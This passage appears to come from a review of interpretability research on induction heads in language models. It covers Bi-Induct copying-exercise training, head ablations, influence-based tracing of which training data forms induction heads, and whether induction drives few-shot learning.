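If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that promotes them might improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this with Bi-Induct, a method that mixes short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third chooses randomly between the two directions.

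At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages. This share fell steadily to zero, averaging one in four. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile. At each size, every version received the same number of training updates as a model trained only on natural text, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller model sizes, Bi-Induct strengthened the induction pattern. High-scoring heads appeared two to three layers earlier, and slightly more of the selected heads had positive scores in the best version (5 against 3, and 8 against 7). Training on reversed copies did not produce heads that specialize in reverse copying.

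The extra induction activity brought no consistent benefit. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct model at each size was within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. The models performed similarly on 19 simple tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues, except at 1 billion parameters, where the natural-text model did clearly better. The natural-text models also predicted ordinary text better at every size. The largest had a perplexity of 14.1, compared with 14.9 for the Bi-Induct models (lower is better).

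The results at 1 billion parameters don't support the paper's claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity. Among the selected heads, 12 had positive scores in the natural-text model, compared with 6 in the version trained on forward copies. The natural-text model also did better on the simple tasks, as one would expect if induction helped. The smaller models are therefore better evidence that more induction activity doesn't improve few-shot accuracy.

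### A visible mechanism and one the model depends on

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* distinguishes a mechanism that shows up in attention scores from one the model depends on, which it calls load-bearing. To find out which kind Bi-Induct produced, the researchers removed the highest-scoring head in each layer and measured accuracy on the 19 simple tasks. They also removed one random head per layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, first without the high-scoring heads and then without the random ones.

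| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing the high-scoring heads did more damage than removing random ones in all 12 models, and at each size it did the most damage in the model trained only on natural text. The researchers conclude that natural text produces induction heads that matter more, while Bi-Induct spreads induction over more heads.

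The random removals make this comparison less clear. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between removing top induction heads and removing random heads is 10.4 points for natural text, 14.1 for forward copies and 12.5 for the mixture. By this measure, the natural-text model depends less on its top induction heads than those two Bi-Induct models do. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads improved the natural-text model by 17% at 0.13 billion parameters.

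As in the earlier ablation studies, a small drop may mean that the removed heads are redundant or that the model makes little use of induction. The researchers favour redundancy for the Bi-Induct models, but they removed only one group of heads per model, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

The distinction is useful, although these ablations leave its application to Bi-Induct uncertain. In Hapax, for example, most of the ten highest-scoring heads attend to the right token and then suppress it.

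### Tracing the heads back to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training samples make induction heads form. They estimated each sample's influence on a head with

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on sample $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random strings. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's parameters only. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which is too large to compute exactly, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. A large positive value means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head.

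The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Samples that influenced one induction head usually influenced others in the same model, but had much less influence on other kinds of head.

These values are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They changed up to 10% of the samples during the period when induction heads normally form. Leaving the influential samples out of the training updates delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating the samples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or duplicating random samples had little effect. They chose the samples using a head's output but measured the outcome with the prefix-matching score,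 so the result doesn't depend on a single measure of induction.

The influential samples mostly affected timing, since the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. The scores kept rising even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of this period. Induction heads seem to form from repetition throughout the training text, and the most repetitive samples speed this up. Hapax had a more lasting effect, presumably because it removed the incentive to copy in every document throughout training.

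Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the prefix-matching score at the end of the test period by 10–16% in the four models. It had no noticeable effect on the models' predictions of Wikipedia text or their recall of facts. Bi-Induct, however, worsened predictions of ordinary text, perhaps because its exercises replaced a larger amount of natural text over a longer period.

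In-context learning improved sooner when the induction heads formed sooner, and later when they formed later. Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss at token 500 minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens, so the result concerns token loss, not few-shot accuracy.

The evidence for the causal claim is also indirect, because the experiment changed the training text rather than the heads. Repetitive text could also teach other parts of the model to use repetition, and those parts might account for some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors remain possible. One could check this by removing the induction heads from the retrained models and seeing whether the difference in token loss disappears.

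### Does the choice of task explain the conflict?

Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads and in-context learning develop together, whereas *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* concludes that the link is weaker than researchers had thought. Most of this disagreement disappears when the measurements are considered separately. Hapax also greatly reduced the token-loss difference. In the two additional pairs of runs, the difference for the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42. For the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

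When the researchers used only tokens that copying could not predict, the difference between ordinary and Hapax models was no longer statistically significant, and the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The smeared-key, Hapax and data-tracing experiments all indicate that copying accounts for much of the token-loss difference on ordinary text.

For few-shot tasks, the results depend largely on whether the answer is in the prompt. The Hapax model did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all the tasks that require selecting something from the prompt. For example, when asked to choose the first of five words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and the Hapax model 17.1%. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found no general loss on tasks that require a new answer.

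The choice of task may also explain why removing high-scoring heads hurt the models in the Bi-Induct study. Its 19 simple tasks include some where copying helps directly, such as choosing a word from a list, and others such as capitalization. We can't tell from an average over all 19 which kind suffered. The Bi-Induct models with 1 billion parameters also did worse than the natural-text model, which could be because they had fewer high-scoring heads or because they had seen less natural text. We can't tell which from the average either.

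Hapax gives the most direct evidence on whether induction is a necessary step towards function vectors. In the two additional pairs of runs, with the answers withheld, both kinds of model stayed below 3% on abstractive tasks until step 3,000 and then improved together. If strong induction heads had to come first, the Hapax models should have fallen behind. Induction may still be the usual starting point for many function vector heads, and the little induction that survives in Hapax models may be enough to help. But a model does not seem to need many strong induction heads to appear suddenly before it can learn tasks from examples.
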